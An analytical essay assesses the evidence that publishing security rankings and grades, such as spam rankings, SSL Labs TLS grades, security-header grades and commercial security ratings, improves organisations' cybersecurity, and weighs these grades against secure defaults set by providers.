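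Publicity probably helped, but the evidence for it is weaker than the two reports' separate results suggest. The result was significant for the public report and insignificant for the private one, which doesn't prove that their effects differed. The six-month estimates imply that large spammers with a public report sent about 19 percent less spam than those with a private one. If the three groups' averages were about equally uncertain, the confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 36 percent less to 3 percent more.

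The paper also gives conflicting definitions of its estimates. A note to its table describes both as comparisons with the control group, but its equations define the estimate for publication as the additional effect of publishing. If the equations are right, publication alone reduced spam by 24 percent, and the case for it is stronger.

Private reports may also have helped for a while, so the results don't show that awareness has no effect. In analyses that adjusted for industry, the reports were associated with 13 to 16 percent less spam in the months right after the emails, and these estimates were significant at the 10 or 5 percent level.

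Very few outsiders could have pressured the public group. The website had 2,370 visitors, and 79 percent of them arrived by direct links, which the researchers took to mean links in their own emails. Most visitors therefore probably came from the ranked organisations. If publicity made a difference, it was mainly because managers thought customers or competitors might look.

He and colleagues warn that botnet operators may also have read the rankings and moved their spamming from listed organisations to unlisted ones, expecting the listed ones to be more alert. That would reduce spam in the public group and increase it in the control group without improving anyone's security.

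He and colleagues also looked for peer effects, where an organisation's spam depends on what others in its industry do. On their main scale, where 1 means no influence, they estimated 1.4 to 1.5. This means that if every organisation in an industry would have cut its spam by 10 percent on its own, their influence on one another would raise the cut to about 14 or 15 percent. But the estimate included the control group, so it can't show that the rankings caused the influence.

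A second test compared pairs of organisations in the same industry. When both organisations had received a report, their spam levels ended up 0.6 to 1.9 percent closer than those of pairs in the control group. The test covered more than a million pairs, so even this small difference was statistically significant.

### Listing the ten worst networks

The group had tried public shaming on its own three years earlier. In May 2011 it launched SpamRankings.net, which listed the ten networks that sent the most spam in the United States and later did the same for Canada, Belgium and Turkey. The site also ranked health care networks. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Ranking Seeks to Protect Internet Users from Data Theft* (2011), the worst offenders among them included networks belonging to Cedars-Sinai in the United States and Konkuk University Hospital in Korea.

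*Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) compared these four countries with Indonesia, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Iran, whose rankings the researchers did not publish. The study covered 1,718 networks. It estimated that publication reduced spam by 17,757 messages a month per network, or 15.9 percent of the average in the countries with published rankings.

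The chief security officer of a listed medical centre described how this could happen. The first time the centre topped the list, staff found that one user's account had sent thousands of spam messages, and they had the user change her password. A month later they found another such account. The officer wrote that the listing "added additional impetus" to stay clean.

The 15.9 percent estimate is much less reliable than the 2014 results because the researchers picked countries where they could get publicity for the site, rather than choosing them at random. Before the site opened, networks in those countries were already sending about half as much spam as networks in the other countries. The statistical model adjusts for earlier spam, but not for every other difference between countries such as Canada and Malaysia.

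Spam was also falling in many places for other reasons. In 2011, Microsoft and its partners shut down Rustock, the largest known botnet, and worldwide spam immediately fell by a third. During the study, monthly spam fell by 69 percent in the United States and by 71 percent in the Netherlands, where the researchers published nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of spam volume instead of the number of messages, they got a coefficient of −2.82, which implies a fall of about 94 percent. They treat this as confirmation because both estimates have the same sign, but getting such different estimates from the same data is a reason to distrust both. For comparison, *Can It Clean Up Your Inbox?* found that a South Korean law that required senders to get recipients' consent and increased penalties reduced spam from Korea by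 16.1 percent.

Rankings can also reassure the organisations they list. Tang and colleagues found that the more spam a country's worst network sent, the less the other networks improved, though the difference was small. *Do Reputational Sanctions Deter Negligence in Information Security Management?* (Tang and Whinston, 2020) later described listing the ten worst organisations in each of four countries as a "reputational sanction". Its design is so close to that of the 2011 study that it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

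### Spam and phishing in Asia

In 2017, a team that included some of the same researchers ran the closest thing to a replication, a randomised experiment on 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. The researchers emailed half the firms three times with their results and published those results on a website called cybeRatings. The other half were controls. This time the index also counted phishing sites, fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords, hosted on a firm's servers.

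Of the 565 firms that received at least one email, 260 opened one and 76 visited the website, according to *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018). The main analysis still compared all 565 with similar controls. This keeps the comparison fair, because firms that open a security report may already be more careful than firms that don't.

Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, report that spam in data from the CBL blocklist fell by about 13 percent relative to the controls, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 24 percent. Among firms that had a spam problem before the experiment, it fell by about 35 percent. Data from a second blocklist, PSBL, showed no effect across all firms and only a marginal one among firms with a spam problem.

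Even the CBL result depends on what small number researchers add to every count before taking logarithms, which they do so that the zeros don't drop out. The effect was significant only at the 10 percent level when Choi and colleagues added 0.01, but at the 5 percent level when Zhuang and colleagues added 1. Adding 0.01 makes a firm's move from no spam to one message count as a much bigger change, so small senders have more influence on the result.

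Neither version found a significant effect on phishing sites across all firms. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a firm has more reason to deal with spam than with phishing sites, because spam is a sign that its own computers are infected, while a phishing site mainly harms strangers. If the firm is a web host, the criminal who runs the site may be a paying customer, so taking the site down would cost the host money. Some hosts' contracts make customers responsible for whatever appears on their sites.

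Most of the firms with phishing sites were web hosts, according to the UBC Sauder School of Business. Zhuang and colleagues found no effect among web hosts and internet providers, but a marginally significant reduction among other firms, which fits the explanation about paying customers. However, only 124 firms in the experiment ever had a phishing site, and the two sources of phishing data gave opposite results for firms that had phishing sites before the experiment. A moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

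Six of 46 firms with phishing sites had removed all of them within two months of opening an email or visiting the website. The researchers give no matching count for the control group, so some of those sites might have disappeared anyway.

In the Asian experiment, every firm that received a report also had its results published, so the effect of awareness can't be separated from the effect of publicity. The spam reduction could have come entirely from telling firms about a problem they hadn't noticed. Only the American experiment could test this, because it included a group that received its reports privately.

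### Blocking the mail and leaving the infection

A company could improve its rank without cleaning its infected computers by setting its firewall to block outgoing email from every machine except its official mail server. People outside the company would receive less spam, but the company's own data would be no safer. The infected computers could still steal passwords or attack other sites.

None of these experiments would have detected gaming. The researchers measured improvement with the same kind of blocklist data they used for the rankings, and had no equivalent of King County's outside inspectors. In the American experiment, the number of addresses sending spam also fell among large spammers in the public group, but blocking outgoing mail would also produce that result. PSBL lets users remove their provider's mail server from the list. Tang and colleagues mention that some organisations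 tried to get their names off SpamRankings.net, but don't say how many did so by fixing the problem.

The medical centre's response fell between repair and gaming. Changing a password locks a criminal out of that account, but within a month another user had given hers away. A lasting repair might have required training staff or changing how they log in, and a monthly spam count can't show whether the centre did either.

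### How long the effects lasted

In Asia, spam was about 15 percent lower after the first email and 16 percent lower after the second. After the third, the estimate was 7 percent and no longer significant. Zhuang and colleagues think firms stopped paying attention after a few months. The effect of private reports in the United States also looks weaker over six months than in the months right after an email, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

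Tang and colleagues say the effect of the 2011 listings grew over time, but their monthly estimates peak in the fifth month and then fall. The estimate for the seventh month is slightly smaller than the one for the first. Measurements in the American experiment ended four months after the second email, so they can't show whether a permanent ranking would keep spam down for years.

### From a spam count to a letter grade

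A company can use a spam report to find which machines to check, but it has to choose what to improve when it gets a letter grade built from dozens of indicators. The rankings also put the most pressure on the worst performers. About 60 percent of the Asian firms had no spam in the CBL data before the experiment, so they could not improve their spam count, however weak their other defences were.

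The Asian index added spam and phishing together, so it provides some direct evidence about combining indicators. After the emails, firms' combined rank within their country improved by about half a place on average. Spam had fallen, but phishing had not clearly changed. A customer who saw only the combined rank could have thought a web host was becoming safer even though it still hosted phishing sites.

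## Web encryption and security-header grades compared with default settings

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. At the start of each connection, the browser and the server agree on a version of TLS, a way to exchange secret keys, and a cipher, the method that scrambles the data.

HTTP Archive (2025) found that 97.3 percent of mobile homepages were served over HTTPS, which uses TLS to encrypt web traffic. But a server can accept many TLS versions and ciphers, including some with known weaknesses, and most visitors don't know which ones it accepts. SSL Labs, a free test from Qualys, grades these settings and suggests changes.

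### How SSL Labs calculates a grade

SSL Labs scores a server from 0 to 100 in three categories. The protocol score depends on which versions of TLS and its predecessor, SSL, the server accepts. The key exchange score depends on things like the length of the keys, and the cipher score depends on the strength of the ciphers. F5's *Security Sidebar*, a guide to improving the grade from a maker of network equipment, gives the formula:

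score = 0.3 × protocol + 0.3 × key exchange + 0.4 × cipher.

A server with category scores of 95, 90 and 90 gets 28.5 + 27 + 36 = 91.5, which would be an A. But since January 2020, SSL Labs has given at most a B to any server that accepts TLS 1.0 (from 1999) or TLS 1.1. If this server accepts either one, raising its cipher score to 100 lifts the total to 95.5 but leaves the grade at B. The administrator has to turn off both versions to get an A.

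Caps stop a long key from making up for an outdated protocol, as it can when scores are added up. This matters because an attacker can ignore the key and attack the protocol. EFF's messaging scorecard had no caps.

SSL Labs has come to rely more on grade caps than on its scoring formula. Its creator, Ristic (2013), announced several early caps, including an automatic F for servers that accepted SSL 2.0. The same update hid the numerical score so that people would focus on the letter. In *SSL Labs Grading Redesign (Preview 1)*, Ristic (2017) described the numerical system as still in use but "largely obsolete". He also admitted that the letters had no defined meanings, which made it hard to grade consistently over time.

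Two Qualys products can give the same server different grades. According to Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process*, SSL Labs gives an F to a site whose certificate (the file that proves its identity) has been revoked, while Certificate View doesn't lower the grade. Ristic never promised a complete measure of security. In a conference talk, Ristic (2010) told administrators, "We don't know what 'secure' means to you", and pointed out that security competes with cost, speed and compatibility.

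### Tightening with advance notice

The table lists some of the main changes that SSL Labs has made to its requirements.

| Date | Server setting | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Accepts SSL 2.0 | F |
| January 2014 | Doesn't support TLS 1.2 | B at most |
| December 2014 | Accepts SSL 3.0 | B at most, or C if open to an attack called POODLE |
| April 2017 | Uses 3DES, an old cipher, with TLS 1.1 or 1.2 | C at most |
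| January 2020 | Accepts TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | B at most |
| March 2025 | Doesn't support TLS 1.3, or doesn't tell browsers to insist on HTTPS | A- at most |

Some of these changes made an A scarce. When SSL Labs began requiring TLS 1.2 for an A, only about 20 percent of the servers in Qualys's own survey supported it (Ristic, 2014, *SSL Labs*), so no more than that share could have had an A. Later that year, Ristic (2014) described the next set of caps as a way to "nudge site operators to improve their configurations". By November 2016, about 43 percent of the surveyed sites had an A, even though the rules were stricter. This rise is consistent with stricter rules improving practice, but server software had also added TLS 1.2 in those years, so many sites could have gained it through a routine update.

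The latest change, which limited sites without TLS 1.3 to an A-, was milder. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026) cites a survey in which 75.3 percent of websites supported TLS 1.3, so the limit applied to about a quarter. Qualys (2025) also stopped checking for a setting, once required for an A+, that protects against downgrade attacks, in which an attacker forces a connection onto an older version of TLS. Qualys' *Announcing SSL Labs Grading Changes for 2017* had already conceded that the setting no longer had much security value, because browsers had stopped falling back to older versions. Sites running on Microsoft's web server couldn't get an A+ because it didn't support the setting, even though this hardly affected their visitors. To keep its grades meaningful, a grader has to remove old requirements as well as add new ones.

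Administrators usually have time to react before their grade falls. Qualys' *SSL Labs Grading Changes January 2017* (2017) promised at least a month's notice of changes and introduced a display of both the server's current grade and its grade under the coming rules. Administrators can therefore see when a lower grade results from new criteria rather than a change to the server. Qualys gave more than a year's notice of the cap on TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Other graders also give advance notice. How's My SSL?'s *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) announced that the service, which rates browsers and other software that connects to websites, would call TLS 1.2 "Improvable" from June 2026 and "Bad" from 14 December.

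Comments on the Qualys posts show administrators acting on these warnings. One found that a server with an A+ would soon get a C because of 3DES, an old cipher. After Ristic pointed to the likely cause, the administrator discovered that a broad setting on the company's network equipment had included the cipher, and removed it before the penalty took effect. This was a real repair, but it probably prevented little harm because Ristic considered the known attack on 3DES impractical.

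Another administrator asked for more warning because customers noticed lost grades first and gave them "abuse for not getting A+". The same person admitted to using SSL Labs reports to ridicule other sites and thought that was the purpose of the service. Ristic strongly disagreed, saying it existed to help people understand their own security. Both uses clearly occur, but a few comments aren't enough to tell how common either is.

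One commenter also accused many sites of cheating by putting a well-configured server where SSL Labs would test it, while customers first reached the company through an unencrypted page. The commenter gave no evidence of intent. But Ristic had designed the test to check only a server's encrypted connections, so a site could get a good grade and still send visitors back to an unencrypted page. Ristic agreed that SSL Labs should probably check unencrypted connections too.

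### Do administrators improve their grades by testing again?

Tiefenau and von Zezschwitz (2018), in *The Struggle is Real*, studied how people use SSL Labs. For 77 days in late 2017, their program checked the service's front page every five seconds and recorded the domains and grades shown there. They excluded 34 domains with an extreme number of tests, including one tested every few minutes. This left 143,626 domains.

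Of the domains tested twice, 64 percent had some form of A, compared with nearly 75 percent of those tested six times. Tiefenau and von Zezschwitz take this as a sign that administrators test, change a setting and test again until they are satisfied. The 3DES repair fits that pattern, and a tool that identifies the fault should make such repairs easier.

But the rise could also come from differences between the people who test twice and those who test six times. Suppose 90 percent of careful administrators' sites get an A and 50 percent of other sites do, however often anyone tests them. If careful administrators run 35 percent of the sites with two tests, 64 percent of those sites have an A (0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 50). If they run 62.5 percent of the sites with six tests, 75 percent of those sites have an A. The share of As is then 11 points higher among sites with six tests, without anyone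 changing a setting.

The comparison could also hide some improvement. An administrator whose site gets an A on its first test has little reason to test it again, so the sites with six tests may have started out worse than the others. Comparing each site's first grade with its last would be more informative, but some administrators would have made the same repairs without a grade, perhaps because they were already setting up a new server.

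Most domains showed no sign of repeated work. About 92 percent were tested only once in their first session, which the study defined as a run of tests with gaps of no more than four hours. Anyone can test any site, so some of these tests probably came from curious customers or researchers who couldn't have changed the server. Of the domains with a recorded final grade, about 21 percent ended with a C or worse.

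The study covered about 0.12 percent of the roughly 115 million domains that used TLS. Tiefenau and von Zezschwitz expected the true number of users to be much higher, but still concluded that administrators actively test only a minority of servers. Even if every test led to a repair, the tests in this sample could account for very little of the web's improvement.

### Settings that the supplier chooses

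Qualys' *Announcing SSL Pulse* (2012) said that so many websites had weak encryption because "the default settings are wrong, the documentation is lacking". If defaults were the problem, suppliers could improve many sites at once by changing those settings, without persuading each administrator to care about a grade.

Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security*, found that suppliers had done much to secure websites' HTTPS configurations by September 2019. They scanned about 678,000 popular websites and graded them with a scheme based on SSL Labs, in which a site's grade was its lowest mark in seven categories. Nearly 40 percent got an A, and nearly 90 percent got an A or a B.

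About half of the sites with an A used Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors and encrypts the visitor's connection for the site. Cloudflare's customers had few settings to choose. They made up about a fifth of the sample, and almost all of them got an A, compared with only about a quarter of the other sites.

The paper also attributes 52 percent of As to a single Cloudflare configuration, but this conflicts with its other figures. The most common configuration was on 14 percent of all sites, which would account for roughly 35 percent of the As. The 52 percent figure fits all of Cloudflare's configurations combined. Either way, one company's choices had a large effect on the average.

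Sites whose exact configuration appeared nowhere else in the sample did much worse, and 57 percent of them got a C or an F. Their administrators often started from poor defaults. Simoiu and colleagues tested 11 default configurations of Apache and Nginx, the two most common web servers, from the versions that came with the Ubuntu operating system, and none earned an A. But 99 percent of sites using Caddy, a web server with secure defaults, got one. Of the configuration advice that the researchers found through web searches, only 7.3 percent would have produced an A.

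Simoiu and colleagues conclude that administrators were not getting better at configuring servers and were moving to providers that did it for them. The evidence that providers did better is strong, but a single scan can't show whether administrators had improved over time. Providers' results may look better partly because careful companies are more likely to choose a good provider, but this can't explain much of Cloudflare's result, since careless customers would have received almost the same settings as careful ones.

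The Cloudflare sites also show how much a letter grade depends on the grader's rules. The company's most common configuration still accepted TLS 1.0, which didn't rule out an A under the researchers' scheme. Four months after the scan, SSL Labs would have capped the same settings at a B. Cloudflare could have restored the grades of tens of thousands of sites by changing one default, possibly without the owners noticing.

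### Advice compared with an automatic change

Cloudflare's records allow a more direct comparison between telling customers about a weakness and fixing it for them. A site behind Cloudflare has two connections, one from the visitor to Cloudflare and one from Cloudflare to the customer's server. In 2021 the company began recommending safer settings for the second connection. Cloudflare's *Automatically Secure* (2025) reports that more than two million domains used the recommendation service, but customers followed only 30 percent of its recommendations.

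Cloudflare then began making the changes itself. Its system tries a safer setting on 1 percent of a site's traffic, increases the share if nothing breaks, and otherwise reverses the change. By September 2025 it had upgraded more than 6 million domains, including over 4 million where the second connection had previously been unencrypted. This wasn't an experiment, and Cloudflare had given its recommendations privately rather than publishing grades. But most of the customers involved hadn't upgraded on their own, even though they could have done so without breaking their sites, often by pressing a button.

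When SSL Labs tests a site behind Cloudflare, it connects to Cloudflare's server, as a visitor's browser would, and doesn't examine that second connection. A site could have had a good grade while its visitors' data travelled unencrypted from Cloudflare to the site's own server. The owner may not have known, so this was usually a limit of the test rather than gaming.

Providers have since introduced post-quantum key exchange, an important protection that the 2025 SSL Labs changes did not require. It is designed to withstand future quantum computers, so it protects people against an attacker who records encrypted traffic now and hopes to decrypt it years later. The security researcher Helme (2026) visited the million most popular websites in June 2026 and got a response from 819,002. Of these, 358,115 (about 44 percent) used post-quantum key exchange. Helme attributes this largely to Cloudflare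 and Google, which had turned it on by default.

In 2025, about 43 percent of human visitors' connections to Cloudflare had post-quantum protection, but Cloudflare's scans found that only around 4 percent of its customers' own servers were ready to use it as their first choice. The first figure is for connections and the second is for servers, but the gap is too large for that difference to be the main explanation.

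Defaults therefore explain more of the progress in web encryption than administrators' responses to their own grades. Grades may still have influenced the people who choose the defaults. F5 published its guide because its customers wanted better SSL Labs grades, and a hosting company that hears the same complaint from thousands of customers has a good reason to change its settings. If this happened often, grades could have had their largest effect through a few engineers at large providers. Testing this would require evidence of why providers changed their defaults, such as internal discussions that mention the grade.

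### The 2020 cap and the browsers

The effect of the grade cap on TLS 1.0 and 1.1 is hard to separate from the effect of browser makers dropping the same protocols, even though the cap had a fixed date and applied to every server. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Mozilla announced in October 2018 that their browsers would stop supporting the protocols in 2020. Qualys' *SSL Labs Grade Change for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 Protocols* (2018) then announced the cap and cited the browsers' deadlines as a reason for it.

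However, the two changes put pressure on different servers. A server with nothing newer than TLS 1.1 was about to become unreachable for many visitors. Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* (2020) counted more than 850,000 websites on such servers in March 2020, including bank and government sites. SSL Labs had already capped these servers at a C for lacking TLS 1.2, so the new cap gave their owners no additional reason to act.

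Browsers already used TLS 1.2 or 1.3 to connect to servers that accepted both old and new versions, so visitors would notice nothing when support for the old versions ended. But these servers' SSL Labs grades would fall from as high as an A+ to a B. If the grade cap changed behaviour, it should have led their operators to turn off TLS 1.0.

*Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) found that about 50 percent of web servers still accepted TLS 1.0 in March 2021, more than a year after the grade cap. The share was almost the same as six months earlier. The figure came from Shodan, a search engine that scans devices on the internet. It shows that many servers still supported the old protocol after the cap and the browsers' removal of it, but not how many dropped it because of those changes.

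No comparable figure from before the cap is available. DigiCert (2018) reported that 88 percent of 150,000 popular websites accepted TLS 1.0, but Shodan also counts obscure servers and the settings pages of home routers. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) put support for TLS 1.0 at around 22 percent, an apparent large fall since 2021. However, only 44 percent of the servers it counted accepted TLS 1.2, which most working websites need. Many of the addresses were probably not ordinary encrypted websites, so part of the apparent fall may come from a change in what Shodan recorded.

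The pandemic created a small gap between the cap and the browsers' move away from TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The cap took effect on 31 January 2020. Mozilla removed the old versions from Firefox in March, as it had announced in *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020), but soon restored them so that people could reach government websites with information about COVID-19. SecurityWeek reported that Google had also delayed its full-page warnings until mid-May. Firefox 78 dropped the old versions again, according to Sophos' *Firefox 78 is out with a mysteriously empty list of security fixes*.

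A researcher with monthly data could check whether servers that accepted both old and new TLS versions turned off the old ones unusually fast between February and May 2020. The result would need careful interpretation, because administrators knew that the browsers would eventually follow. Online shops had another reason to act, because payment card rules had barred them from relying on TLS 1.0 since June 2018.

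Even a very effective cap would have protected few people directly, because only 0.36 to 1.2 percent of connections from the main browsers used TLS 1.0 or 1.1 when Qualys announced the cap. Kopriva thought the remaining support for these protocols in 2021 was hardly a serious problem, because most browsers would no longer use them. Turning off an old protocol improves the score and is good practice, but it may reduce successful attacks by too little to measure.

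### Security headers that are present but weak

Web encryption protects data on its way to the browser. Security headers are instructions that a server sends with a page to restrict what the browser does next. Header graders check for these instructions, and commercial security ratings also use them as signals. In the other half of the June 2026 analysis, Helme (2026) graded the headers of every site that responded and compared the results with those from 2022.

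| Header grade | Sites in June 2022 | Sites in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 2,860 (0.3%) | 10,496 (1.3%) |
| A | 31,281 (3.8%) | 61,350 (7.5%) |
| B | 33,333 (4.1%) | 71,700 (8.8%) |
| C | 38,462 (4.7%) | 40,991 (5.0%) |
| D | 139,632 (17.0%) | 166,412 (20.3%) |
| E | 9,951 (1.2%) | 25,815 (3.2%) |
| F | 564,740 (68.8%) | 440,832 (53.8%) |
| R (redirect) | – | 1,406 (0.2%) |

The share of sites with an A or A+ roughly doubled, and about 124,000 fewer sites got an F. The list of popular websites changes over time, so the table doesn't follow the same sites from year to year. But the improvement is broad, and the grades are still far from all being A's.

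Helme also examined how sites had configured their protections and found many weak settings. Helme has a commercial interest in the subject, because he runs a company that helps websites monitor security headers, but he has published the data for others to check.

A content security policy (CSP) tells the browser which scripts a page may run. It is a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code into a page that other people visit. Of the 170,057 policies that Helme found, 46.8 percent contained an exception called unsafe-inline. For scripts, this exception allows code written directly into the page, which is often where an attacker's code would be. A site with such a policy can truthfully say that it has a CSP, even though the policy may do little against cross-site scripting.

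The 46.8 percent figure is only a rough count of weak policies. Some sites allow unsafe-inline only for page styling, which is less dangerous than allowing it for scripts. Others combine it with a nonce, a random code that identifies the site's own scripts, and modern browsers then ignore unsafe-inline for scripts. But some policies without unsafe-inline don't restrict scripts at all, because the site uses its CSP only to stop other websites from displaying its pages inside their own.

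In the same data, about 90,600 policies did not contain unsafe-inline, which is more than the total number of policies Helme found in 2022 (79,549). More sites therefore avoid this exception now than in 2022, although poorly configured policies have also spread.

The HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) header tells a browser to use only encrypted connections to a site for a set period. Without it, someone on the same café wifi may be able to intercept a visitor's first, unencrypted request and keep the rest of the visit unencrypted. Of the 252,846 sites that sent the header, 69.2 percent set a period of at least a year, and 49.8 percent included all their subdomains, such as mail.example.com. Just 21 percent did both and also asked for preloading, which builds the rule into the browser so that it protects even the first visit.

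Administrators can have good reasons to stop short of that. In a comment on the SSL Labs changes planned for 2017, one administrator wrote that other teams in the company ran subdomains without HTTPS, so a rule covering the whole domain would have blocked visitors from those subdomains. The other 79 percent of sites therefore include some run by cautious administrators as well as some run by careless ones.

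Graders can also unintentionally encourage a weaker setting. Since March 2025, SSL Labs has lowered an A to an A- if HSTS is missing or invalid. The example header that Qualys recommends lasts for only six months and omits preloading. An administrator who copies it meets Qualys's requirement but fails Helme's fuller test. Cloudflare warns that copying settings to get a high rating "can be risky" and advises customers to review their configuration carefully.

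DMARC, an email setting rather than a header, lets a domain's owner tell mail providers what to do with messages that claim to come from the domain but fail a check. The owner can ask them to reject such messages, treat them as suspicious, or deliver them as usual and send reports. Helme found DMARC records for 398,597 sites, and 51.4 percent used the last, monitor-only option, which does not stop forged email on its own.

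But monitor-only mode is also the sensible way to start. A company that rejects failing messages immediately may block its own invoices if an outside billing service sends them. In monitor-only mode, the company can use the reports to find such services before it tightens the setting. Whether a record is just a formality depends on how long it has been in monitor-only mode and whether anyone reads the reports, and a single crawl can't show either.

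X-XSS-Protection is the clearest case of a control that no longer does anything for visitors with current browsers. The header controlled a filter that caught injected scripts, but browser makers have removed the filter, which could itself introduce vulnerabilities. Administrators can add the header without time to phase it in, and 163,114 sites still send it, a number that has been growing slightly.

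### Where the weak settings came from

Critics of grades would expect this pattern if administrators added whatever a grader looked for and then stopped, but other explanations also fit the numbers. An administrator who wants a better header grade before a customer's security review could add a permissive CSP in a few minutes. Writing a strict one can take much longer, because the administrator has to find out which scripts the site needs.

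Mail providers' rules could explain many of the DMARC records. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC record since 2024, and a monitor-only record is enough. A company may have added one to keep its newsletters out of spam folders, without ever seeing a security grade. This would still be checkbox compliance, but with a minimum rule that affects whether its mail is delivered.

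Software templates could explain much of the rest. Helme notes that web frameworks and providers increasingly set one of the privacy headers by default, and its use more than tripled between 2022 and 2026. A template written when X-XSS-Protection was useful could also keep adding that header to new sites for years. Those sites' administrators may not know that the header exists, much less be using it to raise their grade.

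Helme could trace the source of one header, Report-To, which tells browsers where to send error reports. Of the 289,021 sites that used it, 279,362 (about 97 percent) named an address belonging to Cloudflare, which adds the header by default. Without that address, someone might have concluded that hundreds of thousands of administrators had decided to collect error reports.

The crawl records what a site sends, not who chose it or why, so it can't directly identify the cause of the weak policies. Researchers could look for clues in the settings. If thousands of unrelated sites had exactly the same long CSP, a template would be the likely source. If many HSTS headers lasted exactly 15,779,000 seconds, the value in Qualys's example, SSL Labs would be a plausible source, although other guides may use the same number. A jump in monitor-only DMARC records just before the mail providers' deadline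 would suggest that their rules were the cause. Researchers could also ask a random sample of administrators why they added each setting, which would help if they remember adding it.

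## Commercial security ratings as predictors of breaches

Commercial rating firms combine encryption settings, security headers and many other signals into a rating of a whole company, whereas SSL Labs grades one server at a time. The firms sell these ratings as a guide to how likely a company is to suffer a breach.

Much of the demand for security ratings comes from companies that worry about their suppliers. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) gives the example of the retailer Target, whose attackers entered its network with credentials stolen from a supplier. A large company may have too many suppliers to audit, and a questionnaire is useful only if suppliers answer it accurately. Bob Maley, the security chief of the rating firm Black Kite, says that people "describe the program they think they have" (Hinton, 2026, *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside*).

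### How a rating firm builds a score

A ratings firm first has to work out which internet addresses belong to the company it is rating. Edwards and colleagues describe how Bitsight did this in 2015. A researcher started from the company's main website, used financial filings to find its subsidiaries, and searched address registries and routing records for each one. A second researcher checked the result. Bitsight had by then matched 1.8 billion addresses to about 37,000 organisations. SecurityScorecard now rates more than a million organisations and estimates who owns an address from several signals.

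The firm then looks for faults at those addresses. It can find some by connecting to a server and recording its settings. To find infected computers, a company that supplied Bitsight's data worked out which web domains certain botnets would try to contact, registered some of those domains, and recorded which addresses connected to them.

Bitsight combines four kinds of evidence into a rating from 250 to 900, according to IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019). Signs of infection carry the most weight. The other three kinds are diligence (such as prompt patching), risky behaviour by staff (mainly file sharing) and past breaches.

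SecurityScorecard groups its findings under ten headings and converts a score out of 100 into a letter grade, with an A for 90 or above and an F for anything below 60. *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (Sohval, 2024) lists how long each finding counts, such as 45 days for an expired certificate and 90 days when criminals have named the company as a ransomware victim.

An earlier version of SecurityScorecard's formula gave extra weight to a company's lowest-scoring categories, on the reasoning that a company is only as secure as its weakest point. Suppose a company scores 95 in one category and 55 in another. The plain average is 75, a C. If the lower score counts twice, the average is 68, a D.

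### What depends on a rating

Rating firms advertise half a dozen uses, but customers mostly want to vet suppliers and see how their own security looks to others, according to Forrester (2021). Forrester also found that a company's own rating helps its security staff make their case to senior managers, which gives some support to the idea that ratings help engineers get bigger budgets. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* that financial companies in the European Union must continuously monitor the risk from their technology suppliers, which gives them a legal reason to buy ratings.

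Insurers use cut-offs for ratings. Maley said that when a company's ransomware score crosses a set threshold, its application typically goes to a human underwriter instead of being approved automatically. Some insurers use a Black Kite score to decide whether to offer cover at all, according to Hinton (2026), in *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*. A company just on the wrong side of such a threshold has the same kind of incentive to improve its score slightly as a New York restaurant with 14 points.

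### The rating firms' own studies

Bitsight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches recorded by the insurance consultancy Advisen. Fagan, who was a Bitsight vice president, reports in *From the Server Room to the Board Room* that companies rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above.

In *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, Sohval (2022) studied 99,076 organisations that SecurityScorecard had rated throughout 2017 to 2019, with 2,228 usable breaches among them. A breach can lower a company's rating and often goes unnoticed for months, so Sohval used each company's scores from around 90 days before the midpoint of the reported breach dates.

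Security experts originally chose the weights for the ten headings, and with those weights, companies with an F were 5.6 times as likely to suffer a breach as companies with an A. Sohval then used a statistical model to adjust the weights to fit the breaches better, and the figure rose to 7.7. He measured this improvement on the same breaches he had used to adjust the weights, which exaggerates it. The exaggeration is probably small, because there were only ten weights and over 2,000 breaches.

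SecurityScorecard now says that companies rated F are 13.8 times as likely to be breached as companies rated A. Its paper *Applying AI Driven Methodologies to Generate More Meaningful Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024) advertises a 79 percent improvement in "correlation", which matches the increase from the earlier figure of 7.7 to 13.8. The firm therefore seems to be using "correlation" to mean this ratio, which compares only the two ends of the scale.

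Company size could account for some of these gaps. Suppose that large companies have a 4 percent chance of a breach and small ones a 1 percent chance, whatever their ratings. If large companies make up 80 percent of the poorly rated group and 20 percent of the well-rated group, the average risks are 3.4 percent and 1.6 percent. The poorly rated companies then look about twice as risky, even though the rating doesn't help predict breaches once company size is known.

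Large companies tend to have worse ratings. In developed Europe, IHS Markit found an average Bitsight rating of 605 for companies worth over $5 billion and 667 for those worth less than $1 billion. Black Kite found stolen employee logins at 1.7 percent of AI suppliers with ten or fewer staff and at 60 percent of those with more than 1,000. Sohval tried to limit the effect of size by drawing equal numbers of unbreached companies from three size groups, but comparing A-rated with F-rated companies within each group would have been a better test.

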